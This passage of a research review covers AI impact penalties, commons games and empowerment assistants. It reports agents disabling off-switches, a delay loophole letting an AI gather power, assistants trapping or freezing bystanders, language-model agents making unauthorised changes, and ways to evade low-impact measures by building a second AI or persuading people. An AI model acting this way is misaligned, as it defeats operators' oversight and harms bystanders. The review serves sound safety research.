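The planner had great power over people's incomes because it could cut anyone off at any time. It used that power in their favour because its objective was their total income and it had no use for the units itself. The experiment is evidence that a capable AI can help people share a resource, but it does not test what happens when the AI has its own use for the resource.

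### When one player is stronger

Most of the games with artificial agents are limited because the players, though they compete for the resource, have the same abilities and learn at the same speed. Perolat and colleagues ran one experiment with unequal abilities, in which only one of twelve agents could tag the others. That agent took over a small territory, kept the rest out and harvested there sustainably. The other eleven had most of the map but depleted it, and each collected less than the tagger.

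This result is a limited guide to how people would fare alongside a more capable AI. The eleven weaker agents did much of the damage themselves by overharvesting the land they still had. People in their position could agree on limits, appoint someone to enforce them or appeal to a court. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot bargain or reason about each other's thoughts, and that people often solve such problems by negotiating.

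In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one player more power by changing the rules. Four copies of the same language model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and whatever they left doubled each round, up to the original $120. A player earned $1 for every $3 it took, while every $3 left in the pool earned each player 75 cents. In the unequal version, a "king" moved last and could take everything that remained.

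In the main comparison of six models, five kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run when the players had equal power. With a king, only GPT-4o did so in every run, while o3 did so in two runs out of five and the other four never did. Two of the models behaved in much the same way when Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels, so those words did not cause the difference.

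The kings often hurt themselves as well. Four copies of GPT-5 earned a total of about $925, or $231 each, when they were equal players. When one of them was king, all four together earned about $185, so even the king earned less than it would have as an equal. Its extra power let it take more in any one round, but it couldn't profit from that power once the pool had collapsed.

Borah compares the models with 19 people who had played the king in a one-round laboratory experiment and took an average of about $18 from the $120 pool. In the first round of the simulation, GPT-4o took about $17, GPT-5 about $26 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about $73. The people had less reason to hold back because their game had no later rounds, so it is hard to attribute the models' behaviour to power alone.

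These experiments show how quickly competition can destroy a shared resource even when no player wants that outcome, and which features of the environment make it more likely. They cannot show how often a real AI would compete with people, because the designers made every player want the same apples. They may also make recovery look easier than it is. The agents in Harvest needed hundreds of ruined episodes before the harvest improved, and they could keep learning because the orchard was restored at the start of each one.

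Above all, every player in these games depends on the shared supply and suffers when it collapses. In the patch of six spots, a player that shared the apples with only one other had a reason to leave the last three alone, because half of the lost harvest would have been its own. An AI that needed just one more apple, or could get later supplies elsewhere, would bear none of that loss, so it would gain by taking the apple even if it shared the patch only with people.

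## Penalising an AI for changing what others can achieve

An AI that won't need a shared resource later has little reason of its own to leave any for people. Its designers can give it a reason by adding an impact measure to its objective. This penalises the AI for changing the world, or what agents can achieve in it, more than the task requires. Turner and colleagues proposed a well-known version, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in 2019. AUP does not require designers to list everything the AI should leave alone. The need for such a list was the main obstacle to protecting the goods that an incomplete objective leaves out.

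### How the penalty works

Besides its task, the AI has a set of auxiliary goals. It does not pursue them, but it tracks how well it could achieve them. Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the AI's attainable utility for auxiliary goal *i* if it first takes action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing for one step.

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = the sum, over the auxiliary goals, of |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

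SCALE(*s*) = the sum, over the auxiliary goals, of Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

AUP reward = task reward − λ × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

Suppose a robot can earn a reward by making a path, and the shortest route runs through a flower bed. The table lists the values of three auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | If the robot waits | If it makes the path | Change |
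|---|---|---|---|
| Growing flowers | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Storing water | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Delivering stone | 6 | 9 | +3 |

The absolute values of the changes add up to 9 and the scale is 24, so the scaled penalty is 9/24 = 0.375. Counting only losses would make it 6/24 = 0.25. With λ = 1, and ignoring later steps, the robot makes the path only if the task reward is above 0.375.

The robot could also lay the path over bare ground, which would give values of 10, 8 and 9. No goal would become harder, and neighbours who carry stone could use the path too. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, but the AUP penalty is 3/24 = 0.125, so a robot with a task reward of 0.1 would not build the path. Penalising gains as well as losses therefore discourages some changes that would help everyone.

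Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in the AI's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the AI from disabling its off switch. If the operators are about to switch the AI off, disabling the switch leaves it far better able to pursue almost any auxiliary goal than waiting would.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Spilt paint or a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, so the damage can usually be detected even with goals that have nothing to do with people's wishes.

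### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

The 2019 experiments used five gridworlds, each with a task and a possible side effect. The agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt to break, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. It earned 1 point for the task and lost 2 for the side effect, but it couldn't see the deduction. Each of the 30 auxiliary goals gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and λ was 0.67. All the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, except the one without a penalty and the one without a model.

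| Agent | Worlds where it missed the best outcome |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| AUP | None |
| AUP, learning without a model | Off-switch |
| AUP, counting only losses | Off-switch |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Vase |
| Relative reachability | Off-switch, vase |

Relative reachability, an earlier measure, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Turner and colleagues expect it would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised making states easier to reach as well as harder.

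In the crate world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. But when λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so every auxiliary value dropped to zero, the scaled penalty was 1, and the agent received a negative net reward of 1 − λ.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. It earned nothing for leaving green patterns intact, and could easily destroy them while pursuing its rewards. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

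Random goals would have been too hard to learn in such a large world, so the researchers used one goal derived from the agent's own experience. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this reward and then trained on the task with the penalty. The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

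| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Somewhat higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The researchers suspect that the penalty sometimes raised the reward by guiding the agent's learning. They could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. A cruder penalty on any departure from the starting state often prevented more damage than AUP, but it reduced the reward more, and the agent usually earned nothing where yellow cells kept appearing.

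Both studies are about damage, and neither includes another agent with its own goal. In SafeLife, for example, nobody needs the green patterns. The results show that AUP can make an agent more careful with its surroundings, but not whether this would let anyone else achieve more.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Language models that use software tools also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. The rate was nearly as high, at 12.8 per cent, among runs that achieved the user's goal. It ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

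Many of these failures came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. When the request was clear, 4.1 per cent of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The test recorded breaches of permission, whether or not they harmed anyone. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents cause harm, and uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, for example by deleting unrelated files.

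Some remedies are more specific than AUP. *RLVP* (2026) describes training that rewards the outcome and separately penalises bad steps along the way, such as changing something before reading it. In one test, penalising harmful actions cut them to about a sixth without significantly changing task success, although the small model tested rarely succeeded either way. Trainers have to specify the bad steps in advance, which AUP was meant to avoid. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), some systems now block hard-to-reverse actions while an agent is running, which is closer to the idea behind relative reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts λ according to observed errors.

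### Whose abilities does AUP protect?

AUP measures what the AI itself can achieve, which may differ from what people can achieve. Suppose the AI holds four plots of land, people hold four, and two are unused. Today is the only chance to change anything, and each side's attainable utility is the number of usable plots it ends up with. The AI's one auxiliary goal is to farm as much land as possible.

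| What the AI does | AI's plots | People's plots | AUP penalty | Penalty on losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the two unused plots | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Takes two of people's plots | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gives people two of its own plots | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ruins two of people's plots | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

AUP gives the same penalty for taking slack, seizing people's land and giving land away, and no penalty for ruining people's land. Counting only the AI's losses is worse still, because the AI is then penalised only for giving land away. The symmetric penalty does discourage seizure, because land is a rival resource and the AI's gain is a sign of people's loss. Where there is slack, the AI can make the same gain without people losing anything, but it is still penalised.

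The two sides' abilities can also come apart because the AI is stronger. Suppose a robot pushes a heavy cabinet against a door. It can pull the cabinet away again at any time, so the push hardly affects its auxiliary goals, but a person inside the room is trapped. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues proved a limit on such effects. If an agent can get from one state to another in *k* steps, and back in *k* steps, then the attainable utility of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

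(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

If the agent can undo a move in one step (*k* = 1), the move changes attainable utility by at most 1. With γ = 0.97, as in SafeLife, the highest possible attainable utility is about 33, so the change is at most 3 per cent of the maximum. The researchers regard this as an advantage because the agent can move crates and put them back, but it benefits people only if they can move the crates too.

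In Harris and Suo's maze, the AI can trap the human by standing at the entrance to a corridor. Once it is there, staying put counts as doing nothing, so the AUP penalty is zero while the human remains trapped.

Relative reachability has the same gap. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *x* from state *s*, written R(*s*; *x*), as the highest expected value of γ to the power of the number of steps the agent needs to get there. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, one five steps away has 0.59, and one that the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty for being in state *s* when the baseline state is *s*′ is

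the average, over all states *x*, of max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

Relative reachability was designed to be sensitive to the amount of damage. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, reaches its maximum once the agent has broken one vase, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is the same. But relative reachability still measures which states the agent can reach, rather than which states other people can reach.

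Naiff and Goel (2023) point out two ways around such measures in *Low-impact agency*. An AI that is not allowed to increase its own abilities can build a second AI without that restriction, or persuade a person to act for it. And an AI that is already powerful can do a lot of damage while keeping all its own options open, so a penalty on lost options would not stop it.

### Counting other agents' returns

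Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, added other agents' expected future returns directly to the AI's reward. In the basic version, the AI finishes its task and the others act afterwards. When it finishes in state *s*′, it receives

α₁ × its own reward + γ × α₂ × the average, over possible value functions V, of V(*s*′)

Each V(*s*′) is the return that some other agent can expect from that state. The average allows for uncertainty about who the other agents are and what they want. The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, determine how much the AI gives up for them. Of two variants that replace the average, one counts only the lowest V(*s*′), and the other counts losses relative to the starting state but not gains.

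In one small world, the AI plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for the other agents. If the AI's objective uses the average outcome for those agents, it puts the doll close to most of them. If the objective uses the worst outcome, it puts the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. If only losses count, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make at least one agent worse off.

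In another experiment, two agents share a rival resource. Each needs to make a box in a factory, and there is only one key. An agent loses 1 per step, and loses an extra 100 if it cannot get the key. The second agent follows a fixed plan while the first one learns, with α₁ = 1.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
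| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and spares the second a loss of 90, so it is worthwhile once 90 × α₂ is more than 1. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by a further 8 and spares the second a loss of 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ is above 1. A tiny amount of concern for the second agent is therefore enough to prevent most of the loss. An AI that protected only its own abilities would have no reason to return the key, since it could still use the key itself.

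Too much concern for one party can harm another. In a third example, Alice has a garden on the shortest route to an exit, and loses 20 if anyone walks through it. An AI with no concern for her tramples the flowers, while one whose concern for her has a coefficient of 1 walks round them. With a coefficient of 10, the AI accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent, Bob, to take the longer route. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) reuses this example and proposes the method for AIs that act among people with different values. Its main illustration is a robot cook in a shared kitchen, which should clean up and not finish the milk.

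Unlike AUP, the method requires estimating what the others want and putting their returns on a common scale with the AI's. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved either problem, and that a designer could use a negative coefficient to make an AI harm someone. In the sequential version, the AI may also put off finishing so that it never has to face the consequences for others. They prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the AI can finish from any state.

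Another limit is that this approach treats the others' behaviour as fixed. Their value functions measure what they will get if they carry on as usual, which can be less than their attainable utility. An AI could therefore close off an option that people had not been planning to use, and incur no penalty.

### Non-obstruction

Turner later proposed a standard that covers people's unused options. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if turning it on does not make people worse at achieving any of them. For every goal *P* in the set,

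what people would achieve of *P* with the AI on ≥ what they would achieve of *P* with the AI off

In each case, people follow the plan they would really make if *P* were their goal, so the standard covers manipulation. An AI that talks every customer into the same insurance policy, whatever they came in for, obstructs most of the goals they might have had.

Suppose people might have any of three goals, and could achieve a value of 5 for each without the AI. An AI that changes these values to 9, 5 and 5 is non-obstructive, because it lowers none of them. One that changes them to 9, 9 and 2 obstructs the third goal, even though it raises the average from 5 to 6.7. The average can therefore rise while people with a particular goal lose a lot. If an AI is non-obstructive, the average cannot fall, however we weight the goals in the set.

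The choice of which human goals to include matters most when resources are scarce. Suppose there are ten plots of land. If the set includes the goal of using all ten, an AI that uses even one plot obstructs that goal. If every goal in the set needs four plots or fewer, the AI can use the other six. Turner leaves out "silly" goals, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, but there is no sharp line between silly goals and ambitious ones.

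Taken literally, the standard would also rule out some good advice. Suppose people have not decided between two goals, and a new plan would be much better for one and 1 per cent worse for the other. An AI that told them about the plan might count as obstructive. Turner's definition can allow for this by permitting a small decrease. The baseline, which is what people could achieve with the AI off, is a harder problem. An AI that killed people would pass the test if they would be doomed with it off because someone else was about to release a dangerous AI.

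Turner offers non-obstruction as a way to think about AI, because no one can compute what people would achieve under every goal they might have. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analysed non-obstruction formally and proposed their own standard, which requires an AI to follow shutdown instructions without improperly influencing the person who gives them. They proved that this standard preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

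### Problems with baselines and delays

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, but doing nothing is not always safe. Letting go of the wheel on a winding road, for example, leads to a crash. As Krakovna and colleagues note, an AI driver would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilt it anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, say that designers could instead use a known safe policy, such as staying in the lane, as the baseline. This requires expert knowledge of each task.

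The step-by-step comparison removes a good incentive along with a bad one. It stops an agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt. Suppose, however, that an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalised for the future breakage when it opens the door, and closing it does not remove that penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a model of cause and effect to tell the two cases apart. The vase on the belt is intact because the agent did its task, so the agent should not undo that result. Opening the door was only a means of going shopping, so the agent should still prevent the damage it would cause.

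Naiff and Goel warn that undoing an old change may do serious harm, because people will have made decisions that rely on it. They suggest that an AI might be encouraged to clean up after itself only within a short period.

A baseline can also put the AI in conflict with other agents. In the sushi simulation of Krakovna and colleagues, the starting-state baseline led agents to take the dish away under both AUP's measure and relative reachability, while inaction baselines did not. But even with an inaction baseline, an AI can be penalised for changes that people make in response to what it does. If an AI invents a better way to farm and people adopt it, their new farms can count towards its penalty, so it would score better by keeping the method secret.

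In the flower-bed example, the robot would not lower its penalty by dividing the harm into small steps. Suppose it reduces the value of growing flowers from 10 to 4 in six steps of 1, while the other two values stay the same. The penalties are 1/24, 1/23 and so on to 1/19, which add up to 0.28. The penalty for a single step from 10 to 4 would be 0.25.

However, delay does create a loophole, because the penalty for an action can be small if the AI could still take it at the next step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step, and the AI can disable its off-switch now or at the next step. With γ = 0.996, disabling it now gives a value of 250. Waiting one step gives 249, because the AI can still disable the switch afterwards. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the AI is switched off or runs for ever. The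 same flaw benefits an AI that gathers power gradually, since its attainable utility already includes the power it could gather later.

Turner and colleagues deal with this by having the AI imagine doing nothing for several steps after each option. In the off-switch test, an AI that waits is switched off during those steps, so what it can achieve differs greatly from what it could achieve by disabling the switch. This is why the agent with a model passed the test and the one without a model failed. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI that imagines doing nothing after a jump cannot plan its landing. They would rather have it imagine carrying on with its actual plan.

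### The cost in usefulness

A capable AI may find that almost everything it does has a large impact. Weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that an AI with a very good model could predict different storms depending on whether it moved. If its penalty counted such differences, it would have to stand still. Lindner and colleagues mention a possible solution from earlier work, which is to compare how probable outcomes are with and without the action, instead of comparing two exact futures.

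The size of an impact is also a poor guide to its harm. An AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste would choose to release a little poison over a lot of oxygen. Designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about, but then they have to know what people care about, which is the problem the penalty was supposed to ease. Naiff and Goel still think that impact is easier to define than what is good, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is good will agree that it has a large impact. And if the measure sometimes overestimates impact, the AI is merely less useful.

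The designer must also choose λ. A cautious designer would start with a high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does its job. This works if some range of values makes the AI both useful and safe, and if the designer lowers λ in steps small enough not to skip that range. Naiff and Goel add that people might lower λ too far without noticing, because only the AI can foresee some of the long-term effects.

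### Coexistence or inaction?

Whether such a range exists depends on whose gains and losses the penalty counts. In the earlier example of an AI that could farm alone, the AI got 4 from doing nothing, 6 from working with people and 8 from taking their land, while people got 6, 7 and 2 respectively. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty from the AI's payoff equal to λ times some measure of change.

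| What the penalty counts | Change if the AI takes land | Change if it works with people | Values of λ at which it works with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's losses | 4 | 0 | Above 0.5 |
| Any change for people | 4 | 1 | Between 0.67 and 2 |
| Any change in the AI's own payoff | 4 | 2 | None |

With a penalty on people's losses, the AI chooses joint work over seizing the land, which leaves both sides better off than inaction. If the penalty counts any change for people, the AI chooses joint work only when λ is in the right range, and does nothing when λ is above 2. With a penalty on changes in its own payoff, the AI takes the land when λ is below 1 and does nothing when λ is above 1. It never has a reason to prefer joint work, because the plan that benefits it more also has the higher penalty. AUP with other auxiliary goals need not fail so completely, but it has the same weakness to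 the extent that the same things advance those goals and the AI's own.

A penalty cannot create a mutual gain that the environment does not offer. If joint work yields nothing, the AI can only take the land or leave it alone, and the most any λ can do is move people from 2 back to 6 and the AI from 8 back to 4. People are then safe, but they get no benefit from the AI.

Whether a penalty works also depends on the stakes, because the AI can accept the penalty if it gains enough. If the land were worth 80 to the AI instead of 8, a penalty on people's losses would work only if λ were above 18.5, and a penalty on any change for people would not work at any value of λ. Balogh (2026) argues in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* that a fixed penalty is reliable only if there is a limit to how much the AI values its own aims. He proposes instead a veto that removes harmful actions from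 the AI's choices, whatever they are worth to it, and permits the least harmful action if none is safe. In his small simulated worlds, networks with a learned veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, but the designers had to define in advance what counted as harm to the other person.

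## An assistant that helps one person and blocks another

An AI can come into conflict with people even when its only aim is to help someone. A hospital robot might clear a path for a nurse by pushing a trolley in front of a patient's door, so that the patient can't get out. This can happen even though the robot has no use for the corridor itself and the nurse and the patient have no quarrel with each other.

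Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, studied such cases in small simulated worlds, each with an assistant, a *user* it serves and a *bystander* it does not. A later version, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a theorem and a test on 400 computer-generated layouts.

### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant often doesn't know what its user wants. It can try to infer the goal, or it can give the user more influence over what happens next, whatever the goal may be. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this influence and called it empowerment. For a person in a given state,

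empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing the action *A*, of I(*A*; *S*′)

where *S*′ is the state that follows. I(*A*; *S*′) is the mutual information between the two, which is the number of bits that knowing the action reveals about the result. The action can also be a whole sequence of moves.

Suppose a person in a narrow passage has two possible actions, a step to the left and a step to the right.

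| Situation | Result of stepping left | Result of stepping right | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides free | Left cell | Right cell | 1 bit |
| Slippery floor | Left cell, but right one time in ten | Right cell, but left one time in ten | 0.53 bits |
| Box on the right | Left cell | No movement | 1 bit |
| Boxes on both sides | No movement | No movement | 0 bits |

A single box matters a great deal to someone who wanted to go right, but it doesn't change the measure, because moving left and staying put are still two distinct results.

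*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared assistants trained to raise a person's empowerment with assistants that inferred the person's goal. In one test, the assistant could move four blocks that surrounded a simulated person. When a goal-inferring assistant chose between two candidate goals, one of them correct, the person always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was not among the candidates, the success rate fell to 55 per cent because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. With the empowerment assistant, the person reached the goal every time but needed 4.8 steps.

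Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI co-pilot. They approximated empowerment with a quicker calculation, the variance of the positions the craft could reach. People landed successfully in 33 per cent of attempts when the co-pilot's reward included this term and in 17 per cent when it did not. With too much weight on the term, the co-pilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

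More recently, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help programmers. They trained an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To find these points, they measured how far another language model could predict human-written code. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often.

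These studies make a good case for empowerment as a way to help one person, but none includes a second person whom the assistant could hinder.

### A loss compared with what?

Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as a loss relative to a reference assistant. If *J* stands for the empowerment that the bystander can expect over time, then

disempowerment = *J* with the reference assistant − *J* with the trained assistant

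and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if this difference is positive. The reference in their experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

Their theorem concerns actions that help the user and hurt the bystander. Compared with some other action available at that moment, such an action raises the user's expected empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be the number of extra times that the trained assistant chooses such actions, compared with the reference. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. The trained assistant then disempowers the bystander whenever

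η × δ > ε

Suppose the trained assistant blocks the bystander's way five more times than the random one does, and the bystander loses at least 0.4 bits each time. The five extra blocks then add up to a loss of at least 2 bits. If the bystander gains at most 1.5 bits from everything else the trained assistant does differently, the net loss is at least 0.5 bits.

The proof is simple, but its condition is harder to establish because the theorem does not guarantee that ε is small. An assistant that blocks one corridor and opens three others might leave the bystander better off overall, so someone has to measure the bystander's gains before applying the theorem. The size of the user's gain does not affect the calculation and only explains why an assistant that serves the user would keep choosing such actions.

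### Boxes, corridors and a freeze button

Yang and colleagues tested these ideas in Disempower-Grid, a collection of gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their own goal, and in some layouts they must touch a key first. Neither can move boxes or walk through the other. They can share a goal square, and one person's reward never reduces the other's, so any conflict must come from the layout and the assistant's actions.

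The assistant has no information about where the bystander wants to go. To estimate the user's empowerment, it takes each possible first move by the user, simulates everyone moving at random for the rest of a three-step period, and records where the user ends up. The estimate is higher when the user's final position depends more on the first move.

The researchers gave the assistant four levels of ability and first designed one example layout for each.

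| What the assistant can do | What happened in the example layout |
|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | It helped the user less than an assistant that could also pull, but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box into a hallway, shut the bystander in and never pulled the box back |
| Move any box from a distance | It disempowered the bystander although it had no body to stand in the way |
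| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander more and more often |

In the hallway example, the assistant would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box, so the two people's interests did not conflict at that point. The assistant had no reason to choose this Pareto improvement because both options scored the same under its objective. Even a very small weight on the bystander's empowerment would have broken the tie, much as a little concern for the second agent was enough to make the first one return the factory key. AUP would be less reliable here, as with the robot that pushes a cabinet against a door.

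The result did not depend on the exact measure of empowerment. Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the variance of the user's possible positions, the number of positions the user could reach, and the entropy of those positions. All of these assistants disempowered the bystander in the example layouts.

The harm depended more on the walls than on the goals. Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the hallway layout by moving the key and the goals, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, including versions where the two people had different goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box there. The researchers conclude that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a passage that only one person can use at a time. A dead end had a similar effect in Harris and Suo's maze, but there the AI had a goal of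 its own.

### Why freezing led to both the highest and the lowest rates

Hand-made examples can show that something is possible but not how often it happens, so the researchers also tested 400 generated layouts. A program placed walls at random, put the user in a spot that was easy to block, and surrounded the user with boxes. It placed the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The assistant's objective was either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach their goal, and the researchers tested both objectives at each of the four levels of ability. They call the second objective goal inference, although in these tests the assistant could see the goal.

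Depending on the combination, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts. The lowest and highest rates both came from the assistant that could freeze people.

| Objective | Layouts with a disempowered bystander, if the assistant could freeze people | Range over all four levels of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the user's empowerment | 27% | 27–56% |
| Help the user reach a known goal | 96% | Up to 96% |

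An assistant that knows the user's goal benefits whenever the user reaches it sooner. A bystander who crosses the user's path can delay the user, and the assistant can quickly prevent this by freezing the bystander. Because a freeze lasts four steps and the empowerment estimate covers only the next three, a bystander who has just been frozen has an estimated empowerment of zero. An assistant that regularly freezes the bystander will therefore count as disempowering in almost any layout.

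An assistant that maximises empowerment has much less reason to use the freeze. If the bystander is more than six cells away, the two people cannot meet within three steps, so a freeze does not raise the user's current score. It helps only when the bystander is close enough to get in the user's way. This would explain why the assistant learned to freeze in the hand-made example but disempowered the bystander in only about a quarter of the generated layouts.

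Using an assistant that acts at random as the reference probably lowers the figure further, because such an assistant will sometimes freeze the bystander. If one in ten of its actions were a freeze, the bystander would be unable to move for more than a quarter of the time. A trained assistant that rarely uses the freeze but occasionally blocks a corridor can look harmless by comparison, though it might look much worse compared with an assistant that did nothing.

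More ability can also directly make an assistant less harmful. An assistant that can move boxes from a distance does not have to stand in a corridor, and it has more ways to free the user, some of which leave the bystander's route open. An assistant that can only push boxes may have just one way to free the user and no way to undo the damage. How an assistant uses extra abilities depends on its objective, and knowing the user's wishes better did not protect the bystander.

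The percentages do not estimate how often assistants would disempower people in homes or hospitals. Every generated layout starts with a user who is boxed in and a bystander who is fairly free, so the user has a lot to gain and the bystander has a lot to lose. The worlds are also tiny, and a blocked passage matters less in a building with several exits. The simulated people follow fixed path-planning rules and never learn from what the assistant does, whereas a real bystander would ask the robot to move the box or complain to the robot's owner. Asking or complaining is less useful against an AI that acts through software, because the person who loses out may never find out why.

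### Counting the bystander's empowerment too

One remedy is to make the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on the 110 versions of the hallway layout. The user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Compared with the user-only assistant, it significantly increased the bystander's reward but significantly reduced the user's.

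Whether this is a good result depends on the baseline. Compared with the user-only assistant, the joint one leaves the user worse off and the bystander better off. But in a layout that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, both people had more empowerment and more reward with the joint assistant than with a random one, so both gained from having it there. A customer who has paid for a personal assistant might still object, and the researchers leave open whose interests such an assistant should serve.

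They also doubt that the method would work well with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them can take. Another weakness is that a sum allows one person to lose everything if another gains enough. For example, if the assistant raised the user from 1 bit to 3 by reducing the bystander from 1 bit to 0, the total would increase from 2 to 3.

Bits of empowerment may be the wrong thing to add up. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that a person can have high empowerment and no chance of reaching any of their goals. In their example, a person has three steps and might have any one of four goals. A robot can let the person either move towards these goals or play with a board of seven switches.

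- With the switches, the person has eight options at each step, counting the option to do nothing. That makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- With the goals, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or none at all. That makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximised empowerment would give the person the switches, even though none of the four goals involves them. Adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit. An assistant with a joint objective could make the same mistake for two people at once.

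### Protecting the power of many people

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a measure that avoids both problems. It starts from what each person could achieve under many possible goals, then combines the results across people in a way that favours those with the least power.

power of one person = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)²

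power of everyone = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξ × that person's power)

The chance of reaching a goal counts for less if the goal takes longer to reach. Someone who is sure to reach whichever of two goals they choose has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Squaring the chances makes a few reliable options worth more than many doubtful ones. Switches that serve no goal add no power.

The number ξ determines how strongly the measure protects the weakest. The table compares it, for ξ = 1, with a plain sum.

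| User's power | Bystander's power | Plain sum | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 | −0.17 |
| 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 | −0.001 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 | 0.68 |

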